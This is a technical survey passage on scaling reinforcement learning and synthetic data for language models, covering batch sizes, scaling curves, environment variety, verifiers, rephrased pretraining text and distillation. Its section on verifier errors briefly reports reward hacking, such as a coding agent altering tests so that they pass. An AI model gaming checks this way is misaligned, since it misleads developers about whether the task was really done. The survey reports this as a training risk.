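Large batches and sparse updates may be hard to combine, because larger batches work best with higher learning rates, but sparse updates depend on low ones. This is an inference, as no study has tested the two together. Under the square-root rule that the Tencent group used, the learning rate is 10⁻⁶ with 1,024 rollouts per update, 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ with 8,192 and 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ with 32,768. In the PULSE sweeps, training became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

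Going from 1,024 to 8,192 rollouts per update might make each patch up to 2.8 times as large, if the number of changed weights grows in proportion to the learning rate. But the Tencent model needed only 15 updates instead of 120 to reach its target, so even with patches that large, total traffic would fall by about 65 percent.

Stability is a bigger concern. The threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁶ comes from batches of 512 rollouts, and larger batches may tolerate a higher rate. The Tencent group trained at 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ with its largest batches, but it reached the target in six updates, far too few to reveal a collapse like the one Xu and colleagues saw after more than a hundred.

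A higher learning rate could also make each update of delay more harmful, because the policy changes more with each update. If training can tolerate only a fixed amount of change between old and new weights, the staleness limit must fall as the learning rate rises. The ceiling on rollout chips is proportional to the batch size times the staleness limit. Under the square-root rule, doubling the batch size would then raise the ceiling by about 40 percent instead of 100 percent.

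## Scaling studies: what more reinforcement learning compute buys

Extra rollouts are worth generating only if they make the model more capable. The batch-size experiments mostly compared ways to divide a modest amount of reinforcement learning. Scaling studies extend a run much further, or repeat it with a larger model or more tasks, and measure how much performance improves.

### The ScaleRL curve

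Khatri, Madaan and colleagues at Meta and several universities used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, keeping 1,000 of them for testing. Every 100 updates, the model attempted each test problem 16 times. The pass rate is the average share of correct attempts.

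After the first 1,500 GPU-hours or so, the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

For the longest run, the fitted values were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and Cmid = 10,909. After 50,000 GPU-hours, (10,909/50,000)^1.70 is 0.075, so the model has made 1/1.075, or 93 percent, of its possible gain. The last column below assumes a starting pass rate of 25 percent, chosen only for illustration.

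| GPU-hours | Share of the possible gain | Pass rate, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,909 | 50% | 44.8% |
| 50,000 | 93.0% | 61.7% |
| 100,000 | 97.7% | 63.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.95% | 64.5% |

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and then continued the run to 100,000. The later scores stayed close to the prediction. By then the model had little left to gain, so the test mainly confirmed that the run levelled off where predicted. That was not obvious in advance, because a power law, the usual formula for pretraining, put the ceiling at 100 percent when they fitted it to the same data.

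### What raised the ceiling

The ScaleRL training recipe combines existing methods that did well in smaller comparisons. The study then varied one feature of the run at a time. Three repeated runs suggest a margin of error of about 0.02 for the performance ceiling.

| Run | Ceiling (A) | GPU-hours to half the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, 768 rollouts per update, up to about 14,000 tokens each | 0.610 | 2,542 |
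| 512 rollouts per update | 0.605 | 2,818 |
| 2,048 rollouts per update | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Up to about 32,000 tokens per rollout | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters | 0.710 | 4,242 |

The larger batch was slower at first but reached a higher ceiling. If the starting pass rate was between 25 and 40 percent, the two fitted curves cross somewhere between 30,000 and 42,000 GPU-hours. A developer who compared the two batch sizes in a short experiment would have chosen the worse one for a long run. Small batches also stopped improving early on separate mathematics tests, even while the pass rate on the held-back problems kept rising. (The paper in one place counts the 2,048 as problems, which would mean 32,768 rollouts, but its comparison with the standard 768 implies rollouts.)

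Longer rollouts had much the same effect. They suit a pool less well than larger batches do, because they don't let a run use more chips once it has reached its staleness limit.

Model size mattered most. The larger model, Scout, surpassed the smaller model's best performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its ceiling was ten points higher. The size of the pretraining run therefore still matters when rollouts are pooled, because what reinforcement learning can achieve depends heavily on the model it starts from.

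The study also includes the longest test of delayed rollouts. A staleness limit of eight updates worked as well as a limit of four. The longest run kept the limit of eight for 7,400 updates, many times longer than the experiments in which stale rollouts caused a collapse. The recipe probably helped, because its loss function caps large importance ratios instead of dropping the tokens that have them. A standard GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues attribute mainly to rollouts that ran over the length limit.

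Small numerical differences also mattered. The trainer and the rollout workers run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. In an early version of the recipe, calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers on both sides raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The fix made little difference to the finished recipe on the 8-billion-parameter model, but it helped Scout. A pool of scattered machines would probably mix different kinds of chips, which the study did not test, and might need more care with these numerical differences.

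Individual runs used 80 GPUs, 64 to generate rollouts and 16 to train the model. At that size, 100,000 GPU-hours take 52 days, at about ten minutes per update.

### A fixed model and a fixed set of tasks

Khatri and colleagues label their equation "fixed model and training data". In these runs, more compute meant more passes over the same problems, so the ceiling of 0.645 applies to one 8-billion-parameter model trained on one set of mathematics problems with one recipe. The results for Scout show that it is not a limit on reinforcement learning in general. But a developer who keeps the model and the tasks the same cannot get past it by adding machines. In the example above, ten times the compute of the longest run would add less than one percentage point.

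Predictions from such curves are also less dependable outside the training tasks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps with 8,192 rollouts per step. They fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable over those 200 steps and separated only when the runs continued to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. A model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and some programming began to level off. Predictions held up well for mathematics tests but were much less reliable for programming and planning.

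A straight line on such a chart can therefore be the middle of an S-curve that levels off beyond the plotted data. This ambiguity affects the best-known argument that reinforcement learning scales badly, which relies on such lines.

### Ord's exchange rate

Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two ways of improving a reasoning model. A developer can use more compute for reinforcement learning, or let the trained model write more tokens per answer, which uses more inference compute. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it published charts showing how each affected accuracy on AIME problems. Accuracy rose from about 20 to 80 percent with a hundred times the inference compute, and from about 33 to 66 percent with a hundred times the training compute.

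The training line is therefore about half as steep. On a logarithmic scale, half the slope means twice as many tenfold increases, so Ord's exchange rate amounts to squaring:

increase in training compute = (increase in inference compute)²

By this rule, a tenfold increase in training compute raises scores about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute, and a 10,000-fold increase in training compute raises them as much as a hundredfold increase in inference compute. The numbers are rounded. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 4,300 times the training compute. A later OpenAI chart shows o1 and its successor o3 rising from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase, and at that rate the same gain from 20 to 80 percent takes about 7,400 times the training compute.

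If all 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 could be pooled and used in one reinforcement learning run, it would have about 12 times the computing power OpenAI had then. If the rule still held at that scale, the gain would roughly match that from letting the model write about 3.4 times as many tokens.

Ord goes further and compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about a hundred times as much pretraining compute. Two earlier studies suggest that such an increase is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference compute, which Ord squares to get an equivalent millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because it started as a tiny share. If it grows from 1 percent of pretraining compute to 10 percent, the total rises by only about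 9 percent. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected one or two more jumps to end the period when gains took little extra compute.

### Objections to the exchange rate

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that more inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve, but treats the 10,000-fold figure as weakly supported because Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts with few details. Better methods can also make the training line steeper. In the ScaleRL study, the recommended recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable tests, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3. If OpenAI's training line had been twice as steep and its inference line unchanged, matching a hundredfold increase in inference would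 have taken a hundredfold increase in training instead of a 10,000-fold one.

Comparisons between released models add little support for the exact rate. Ord notes that o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same scores on two tests, which fits the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning. But OpenAI has not published that figure, and the models may differ in their pretraining, data and methods. The o1 and o3 training curves are better evidence because they follow models during training.

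Another objection is that the exchange rate only covers tasks where both training and inference help. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning also lets models complete tasks that earlier versions could not complete with any amount of inference, including many long software tasks used by the evaluation organisation METR. Ord replies that much of this ability comes from making good use of longer outputs, which users still have to pay for every time. Both claims can be true, because training may be what makes the longer outputs useful, in which case inference alone could not have produced the same result.

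Cheng, Huang and colleagues gave models up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 percent. On the 2024 AIME problems, the same training raised accuracy on single attempts but lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024. They argue that training mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. It can make a rare useful strategy common, so that the model solves problems that were practically out of reach, but it can also suppress a useful strategy, so that the model fails on problems it could once have solved with enough attempts.

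The cost of long outputs also falls over time. Developers can distill an expensive model's solutions into a smaller one, so later models keep some of the gains without repeating the same reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. For example, reaching about 27 percent accuracy on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. Because the price per token was higher in December, the cost fell about threefold over those eight months. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks may overstate the smaller models' abilities, because distilled models tend to do better on tests than on unfamiliar work.

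### How much information a rollout yields

Ord offers a possible reason for poor scaling in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, every token of text tells the model something about its predictions, perhaps 3 bits per token late in training. In reinforcement learning, thousands of tokens may lead to a single verdict of success or failure. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the verdict carries on average

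H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50 percent, 0.47 bits at 90 percent and 0.08 bits at 1 percent.

In the main example, each update uses 8,192 rollouts of 50,000 tokens. The rewards carry at most 8,192 bits, or one kilobyte, of information. Pretraining on the same 410 million tokens at 3 bits each would provide about 150 megabytes, or 150,000 times as much. On the longest agent tasks, with a million tokens or more per rollout, the ratio would be in the millions.

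Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives some experimental support for the idea that a model has little information to absorb from reinforcement learning. The smallest possible LoRA adapter for Llama 3.1-8B, with about 3 million parameters, learned mathematics as well as full training did. The rewards from the run's roughly 320,000 rollouts carried at most 320,000 bits, which even this adapter could easily hold.

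But the Tencent model reached its AIME target with at most 15 kilobytes of information from rewards, spread over 122,880 rollouts. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that so little information can be enough because a pretrained model already has most of the knowledge it needs, and each reward concerns the very thing the developer wants to improve, whereas most of what pretraining teaches is irrelevant to the task. The essay adds that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well in practice than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a signal on every token. The number of bits alone therefore can't determine how well training works.

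A constant shortage of information can't explain a flatter line either. If every rollout yielded a thousandth of the information, a run would need a thousand times the compute to reach any given score, which would shift the line sideways on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The slope falls only if each unit of compute yields less information as training goes on, for example because rollouts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number already completed, total compute grows with the square of the number of rollouts, so a hundredfold increase in compute produces only ten times as many. That alone could halve the slope, but how far it explains OpenAI's charts is unknown.

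The information argument is more convincing about breadth. Ord suggests that reinforcement learning can take a model very far on the skills it practises but, unlike pretraining, does little for thousands of other subjects. The results of Cheng, Huang and colleagues partly support this. Training on mathematics always improved mathematics scores, while scores in other fields rose or fell depending on the model and the test. A developer who wants broad gains from a large pool of computing power therefore needs a wide range of tasks.

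### Adding tasks and environments

Several studies from 2026 increased the number of environments, the settings in which a model acts. One environment, such as a simulated office system with its own tools and rules, can contain many tasks.

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three ways to expand training: more environments, more tasks, or more rollouts. It covers Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. In the tests of environments and tasks, every run had 1,000 updates and about two million rollouts, so additional variety did not come with additional compute. The results follow the formula

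L = K D^(−α) + L∞

where L is the remaining error, D the quantity being increased, and L∞ the error that would remain with an unlimited amount of it. A larger α means faster improvement. Environments had the largest exponent at all three model sizes, tasks came next and rollouts had the smallest. With few environments, adding tasks achieved almost nothing.

For rollouts, α was 0.07 to 0.08 after a correction for the additional tokens. At that rate, ten times as many rollouts would remove 15 to 17 percent of the error that more rollouts can remove. This is a problem for pooled computing, because additional rollouts are what a pool provides most easily. A developer could get the gain from environments without additional chips.

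*Agent-World* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that use software tools. As the number of training environments rose from zero to 1,978, the average score on four tests increased from 18.4 to 38.5 percent. Most of the improvement came within the first 500 environments, but scores were still rising slowly at 1,978.

Adding more training environments can lower performance. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), the success rate of agents that work with images and text peaked at 66.3 percent on familiar kinds of tasks with 40 environments, then fell to 42.1 percent with 160. On unfamiliar tasks, it peaked at 36.4 percent with 60 environments and fell to 23.6 percent with 160. Each environment supplied 256 training samples in these runs, so the decline was not caused by having fewer samples per environment. A selected mixture of environments did better than the full set, which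 had about 5.7 times as much data.

These results suggest that a well-chosen variety of tasks can improve a model more than a fixed task set would. None of the studies fitted ScaleRL's curve before and after adding tasks, so the results don't show how far its ceiling would move. The clearest measured increase in that ceiling still came from using a larger model.

### Running out of useful tasks

A large pool gets through tasks quickly. The main example uses 1,024 problems per update, with eight rollouts per problem. One pass through 52,000 problems, about as many as ScaleRL used for training, would take 51 updates, or eight and a half hours. At the staleness ceiling, with an update every 125 seconds, it would take less than two hours.

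Problems also become less useful as the model improves. ScaleRL permanently removes any problem that the policy solves at least 90 percent of the time, which raised the performance ceiling in the early comparisons. The set of useful problems therefore shrinks during training, and a developer must add harder ones to keep the machines doing useful work. *SCALER* (2026) argues that the supply of useful reward signals often limits training more than the optimizer does. Its system generates tasks of adjustable difficulty and replaces environments from which the model has stopped learning.

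Models can do part of the work of creating training tasks. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly makes existing environments harder. On one test, the changes reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate from 86.67 to 28.57 percent, and models trained on the harder environments improved. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 synthetic ones of four kinds. Llama 3.1-8B solved more programming problems within ten attempts, and did better on mathematics, when trained on the synthetic problems. A pool could use some of its chips to write and test such tasks for the other chips to run.

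Automatic generation works best where a program can construct both a problem and its answer. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses such tasks to control how many reasoning steps a solution takes. Training still followed a regular power law as the number of steps grew, and carefully ordering the tasks made training more efficient. A realistic month of accounting work is harder to generate, as is a reliable way to check whether the model did it well.

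Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI labs and concluded that making tasks had become a key bottleneck. Without varied, high-quality tasks, developers risk wasting much of any additional compute. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that one task uses $480 of compute in a single run, at 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens and $15 per million tokens, and $2,400 if developers use it five times. Saving a few dollars on the task could therefore waste more in compute than it saves. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Tokens from machines that would otherwise sit idle would also cost less, which would make simple tasks more worthwhile for a pool.

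### When the verifier is wrong

More tasks are useful only if the verifier scores them correctly. Epoch AI's interviewees said one of their main concerns was reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a coding agent might alter the tests instead of fixing the program.

Verifier errors do the most harm on hard problems, which are also the ones that can use the most rollout chips. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1 percent of wrong ones. If the policy is right half the time, about 99 percent of the accepted rollouts are correct. If it is right once in a hundred attempts, the verifier accepts about 199 of every 10,000 rollouts, and 99 of those, nearly half, would train the model on wrong answers. Generating ten times as many rollouts would not change that proportion.

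A pool could use some of its computing power for better checks, such as longer tests or several independent reviews by models. If two checks each let through 1 percent of wrong answers and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would let through only 0.01 percent, and 99 percent of accepted solutions to the hard problems would be correct. But two copies of the same model are likely to miss many of the same errors, and training pushes the policy toward errors that both miss.

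## Experiments on training with synthetic data

A large pool of chips could generate an ordinary pretraining dataset in days or hours. The benefit depends on how much a model learns from the text and how much computation that learning justifies. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that small models generating a few versions of each document are usually enough for pretraining text, which would leave most of a large pool idle. Solving hard problems and training specialist models can use many more chips.

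### Rephrasing existing text

Rephrasing starts with a natural document, such as a web page. The generator rewrites it as instructed, for example as a list of questions and answers. A filter discards versions that are garbled or no longer match the source. The trainer uses the rest as ordinary pretraining text, usually along with natural documents. The generator needs little knowledge of its own because the facts are already in the source.

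*Kimi K2* (2025), a report by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI on a model with a trillion parameters, describes a method for rewriting long documents. Software cuts the document into chunks, and the generator rewrites them in order, using its earlier output as context. This gets around models' tendency to write only a limited amount of text at once. A check then compares the meaning of each new passage with the original. Each chunk depends on the output before it, but separate machines can process separate documents.

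Moonshot compared rephrasing with simple repetition by training an early checkpoint of the model on encyclopedia text. It then measured accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Rephrased versions of each text | Passes over the data | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original text) | 10 | 23.76% |
| 1 | 10 | 27.39% |
| 10 | 1 | 28.94% |

Training took roughly the same amount of computation each time. The first rephrased version added 3.6 points. Writing ten versions instead of one required ten times as much generation but added only another 1.6 points. Moonshot rephrased each of its other large collections at most twice.

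### Writing new text from prompts

A generator can also write without a source document. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) made textbook-style data this way at Meta. They sampled keywords from web pages to get a wide range of topics, and a 7-billion-parameter model wrote chapters of about 450 tokens for various audiences, often with exercises. After light filtering to remove faulty text, the chapters went to the trainer. Because the generator supplies the facts, its errors and gaps end up in the data.

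SYNTH, a dataset from the company Pleias, combines the two approaches. *It's All Training* (2026) describes how 58,698 Wikipedia articles and some smaller sources, about 80 million tokens in all, were turned into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. One model writes questions under randomly chosen constraints, such as difficulty, language and kind of user. A second model is given each question with its source paragraph and a related paragraph, and writes the reasoning and the answer. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged reply, because otherwise the trained model would learn to answer everything confidently.

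Only a small part of this process used an expensive frontier model, which wrote the examples for fine-tuning the two generators. These smaller models then produced most of the data.

### Keeping only verified solutions

For problems with checkable answers, the generator writes several attempts and a verifier scores them. The developer discards the failures and trains the model to predict the tokens of the successful solutions, much as in pretraining. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, but verified solutions don't go stale. Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-1 and SYNTHETIC-2 are datasets of this general kind made on pooled machines.

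Discarding failed solutions can create work for many machines. If the generator succeeds once in 20 attempts, it writes about 20 solutions for each one the trainer receives. At the speeds in the main example, one trainer chip could then use the output of about 39 generating chips. But the filter favors easy problems. With ten attempts at each, a problem the generator solves 90 percent of the time yields nine times as many correct solutions as one it solves 10 percent of the time, so developers may want to cap how many they keep per problem.

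Some kinds of problems can be generated without having to discard any. For its arithmetic data, Pleias took about 3,000 problem templates with symbolic solutions, changed the numbers at random and used a program to recompute each answer.

### Generating tasks and environments

A model can also write tasks for reinforcement learning, along with the tools or simulated setting each task requires and a verifier. Other models attempt each task, and the developer discards it if the verifier is faulty or if the attempts all succeed or all fail. The trainer receives data only after rollout workers have attempted the remaining tasks.

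Writing a task usually takes much less computation than practising on it. At Mechanize's figure of 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens each, practising on one task takes 32 million tokens in a single run. Even if a model used a million tokens to write and test the task, that would add only about 3 percent.

Moonshot's pipeline for Kimi K2 generates tools, agents and tasks, has the agents attempt the tasks in simulated and real environments, and keeps the interactions it can verify as correct to use as training demonstrations. Moonshot built it because natural text contains few examples of long-term planning and tool use.

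### How much synthetic text to mix in

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared unfiltered web text, two styles of rephrased web text and their synthetic textbooks, alone and in mixtures that were one third or two thirds synthetic. They measured each model's loss on held-out English text from a range of sources.

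Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on web text, and training on synthetic textbooks alone was clearly worse. But with larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as web text alone. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was about 30 percent. The best share of synthetic textbooks was often below 5 percent in small runs and rose with scale.

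The speedup sounds larger than the improvement in loss behind it. Kang and colleagues fit the loss with the formula

L(D) = B/D^β + E

where D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and B and β are constants. If β were 0.3, for example, cutting the reducible part of the loss by 40 percent would take 5.5 times as much data. A mixture that achieved the same cut would count as 5.5 times as fast. The unfiltered baseline also leaves more room for improvement than the cleaned web text that most developers use.

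The choice of baseline also matters in *BeyondWeb* (2025), by Maini, Dorna and colleagues at DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on their data reached the same accuracy 7.7 times faster than one trained on RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset, using 23.2 billion tokens instead of 180 billion. The speedup over Nemotron-Synth, an existing synthetic dataset, was 2.7 times.

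Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 tests. Mixtures with 10 to 90 percent synthetic text all beat DCLM, a well-filtered web dataset, and those with 60 to 80 percent scored highest. The format of the synthetic text also affected the scores. When half the text was synthetic, rewriting pages as mathematics problems gave a score of 15.3 and rewriting them as tables gave 14.8, compared with 13.1 for a Wikipedia-style paraphrase and 13.8 for DCLM.

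The two studies probably disagree about the best share partly because they measured different things. Kang and colleagues tested how well models predict natural text, which favors models trained on natural text. Niklaus and colleagues used test questions and caution that structured data may help partly because it resembles the tests. Their models did better on factual knowledge and reading comprehension but worse on some tests of common sense.

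How well SYNTH performs can depend heavily on the form of the test. *It's All Training* compares 600-million-parameter models that differ only in their pretraining data. The model trained on SYNTH beat models trained on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice questions, even after the other two received extra training in answering questions. But when Niklaus and colleagues trained a larger model on SYNTH, it scored 10.0, well below DCLM's 13.8. They scored the probability of each possible answer, so a model didn't need to know how to respond to a question. The two studies also used different natural datasets. SYNTH may therefore be an efficient way to teach a small model to answer questions, but not a good general replacement for web text.

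### Whether a better generator writes better data

The size of the generator largely determines how much computation rephrasing can use. Niklaus and colleagues tested Gemma 3 generators of five sizes with the mathematics format and trained models of four sizes on the output.

| Parameters of the trained model | 270M generator | 1B generator | 4B generator | 12B generator | 27B generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
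| 500 million | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

The smallest generator did worst in every row. Increasing the generator's size beyond 1 billion parameters did not consistently improve results, even though generation with the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models took 5 to 10 times as much GPU time.

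Other studies found a somewhat higher threshold. In DatologyAI's test, replacing a 1-billion-parameter Llama generator with a 3-billion one raised average accuracy from 47.3 to 48.8 percent, and an 8-billion one raised it to 49.2. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter generator beat a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one was no better than the 8-billion one, and was worse for one style. More complicated instructions may also need a larger generator. Niklaus and colleagues got better data from a 4-billion-parameter generator than from a 1-billion one when the prompt had the generator plan before rewriting.

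A model's own test scores are also a poor guide to the quality of the training data it generates. Of the four model families that Maini and colleagues compared, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest scores but produced the best training data. The variety of a model's outputs may matter more. When Niklaus and colleagues asked Qwen3 for mathematics problems, 7,619 of 10,000 outputs began with the same word. SmolLM2 followed the instructions less well, and only 68 percent of a sample of its outputs had complete solutions, but its outputs were more varied and models trained on them performed better.

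These results greatly reduce the number of chips that rephrasing can use. Niklaus and colleagues generated their 486-billion-token dataset, FinePhrase, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model in about 14,700 H100-hours, or 33 million tokens per H100-hour. If a developer wanted 30 percent of a 33-trillion-token dataset to be rephrased text, generating those 9.9 trillion tokens at the same speed would take about 300,000 H100-hours. The main example's maximum of 16,400 chips could finish in 18 hours.

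By the usual rule of six operations per parameter and token, training a model with 49 billion active parameters on the full dataset would take about 9 million H100-hours at 30 percent of peak speed. Generating the synthetic part would therefore add about 3 percent to that total. REWIRE, an earlier rephrased dataset, used a 70-billion-parameter generator and produced about 1.1 million tokens per H100-hour. At that rate, generating the text would take about as many H100-hours as training the model. But in the tests by Niklaus and colleagues, REWIRE scored 13.5, while the best FinePhrase format scored 17.2.

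The results for rephrasing don't apply to hard problems, where the generator has to find the answer. Suppose a strong model solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts and a weak one in 0.1 percent. The weak model needs 1,000 attempts per solution, while the strong one needs 20. Even if each of the weak model's attempts uses a tenth as much compute, it uses five times as much per solution. Pleias chose Qwen3-8B for its arithmetic data because it was more accurate than the larger Gemma 3 12B.

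### When natural text runs out

A developer that runs out of good text before it runs out of computing power might keep generating new versions of the same documents. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of this approach in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. They started with 164,000 web documents containing 200 million tokens, had an 8-billion-parameter model write up to 32 rephrased versions of each, and trained a 300-million-parameter model for as long as it kept improving.

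The loss on natural web text fell from 3.55 without synthetic data to 3.41 with 32 versions, where it seemed to level off. Kim and colleagues estimate that matching this result with natural text alone would take 1.48 times as much natural text. The versions averaged 708 tokens, so the generator wrote about 3.7 billion tokens to replace 96 million natural ones, nearly 40 for each.

Combining the versions into long "megadocuments" worked better than keeping them separate. One method joins all the rephrased versions of a document and puts the original at the end. The other inserts explanations, written by the generator, that connect each part of the original to the next. With 32 generations per document, these methods were equivalent to having 1.64 and 1.80 times as much natural text, respectively. Their advantage also grew with the number of generations, so a pool could usefully generate more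 text this way.

However, much of the growing advantage came from longer training. The best megadocument runs trained for five times as many steps before overfitting as the best runs with separate versions. When Kim and colleagues held the training settings fixed, megadocuments still helped, but the advantage no longer grew with more generations. The trainer must therefore do more sequential work to use the extra text.

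DatologyAI's experiments suggest that synthetic text has to add more than length to outperform natural text. With 10 billion tokens of natural text and a training budget of 20 billion tokens, repeating the text gave an average accuracy of 45.5 percent. Having a model continue the documents gave 46.2 percent, the same as training on 20 billion tokens of natural text. Rephrasing good documents, without adding other sources, gave 49.2 percent. The models that generated the text were trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, so some of the gain may come from that training.

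Variety also matters more in long runs. DatologyAI trained 1-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. Data in a single style had an early advantage over web text that later levelled off or shrank, while the advantage of DatologyAI's own, more varied data kept growing.

### Model collapse

If each model learns from text written by the one before, errors can accumulate and rare material can disappear. Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse in work published in 2023 and 2024. If an expression occurs in one of every 1,000 documents, a model that reproduced that distribution perfectly would still omit it from 37 percent of 1,000-document samples. A new model trained only on one of those samples would have no examples of the expression to learn from, and neither would any model trained on its output, which could lose other rare expressions in the same way.

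According to Kang and colleagues, Dohmatob and colleagues made the stronger claim in 2024 that collapse could occur after a single round, even when only 1 percent of the training data was synthetic. Their language experiment used a 124-million-parameter model trained on simple stories.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued, also in 2024, that a developer can avoid collapse over successive generations by keeping the original data and adding synthetic text to it. If each round adds as much text as the original dataset contained, natural text makes up a tenth of the total after nine rounds, but all of it is still there. Filters and verifiers also help by adding information from outside the generator, such as whether a program passes its tests.

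Newer pretraining experiments have had mixed results. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse in models trained on rephrased text, although the rephrased text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than web text. Their results with textbook data were closer to the prediction of collapse, with higher losses, especially in small runs. Niklaus and colleagues found that adding natural text improved results with all four of their synthetic formats. The score rose from 12.3 to 14.3 for tutorials but barely changed for mathematics problems. The improvement was mainly on tests of everyday language, where natural text has a variety that their generators did not reproduce.

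These experiments cover one round of generation. They are weaker evidence about a loop in which each version of a model writes the training data for the next. A large pool could run such a loop quickly. Developers also have to deal with machine-written text in the data they collect from the web. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on two DeepSeek models, describes filters that remove mass-produced and templated pages from web data to reduce the risk of model collapse.

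### Training specialists and combining them

A developer can also divide training by subject. Separate groups of machines train specialist models, called teachers, in mathematics, programming and other fields. One general model, the student, then learns from all of them.

The simplest way to combine several teacher models into one student is to train the student on solutions the teachers write. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by distilling patterns of checking and reflection from a single teacher, a model in its R1 series. More recently, according to *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni each combined several specialists into one general model.

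For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained each specialist first on examples and then with GRPO on tasks from its field. It also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning. V3.2's training had included a reinforcement learning stage on mixed tasks, but for V4 DeepSeek replaced it entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own rollouts. At each position, the trainer compares the student's probabilities for the next token with those of the relevant teacher. The loss to minimize is

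L = Σ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ teacher i)

where wᵢ is the weight given to teacher i. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the student gives two possible tokens 50 percent each, while the teacher gives them 90 and 10 percent. The divergence is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. If training moves the student to 80 and 20 percent, the divergence falls to 0.04, and it reaches zero when they agree. The student therefore gets guidance on every token instead of one verdict per rollout.

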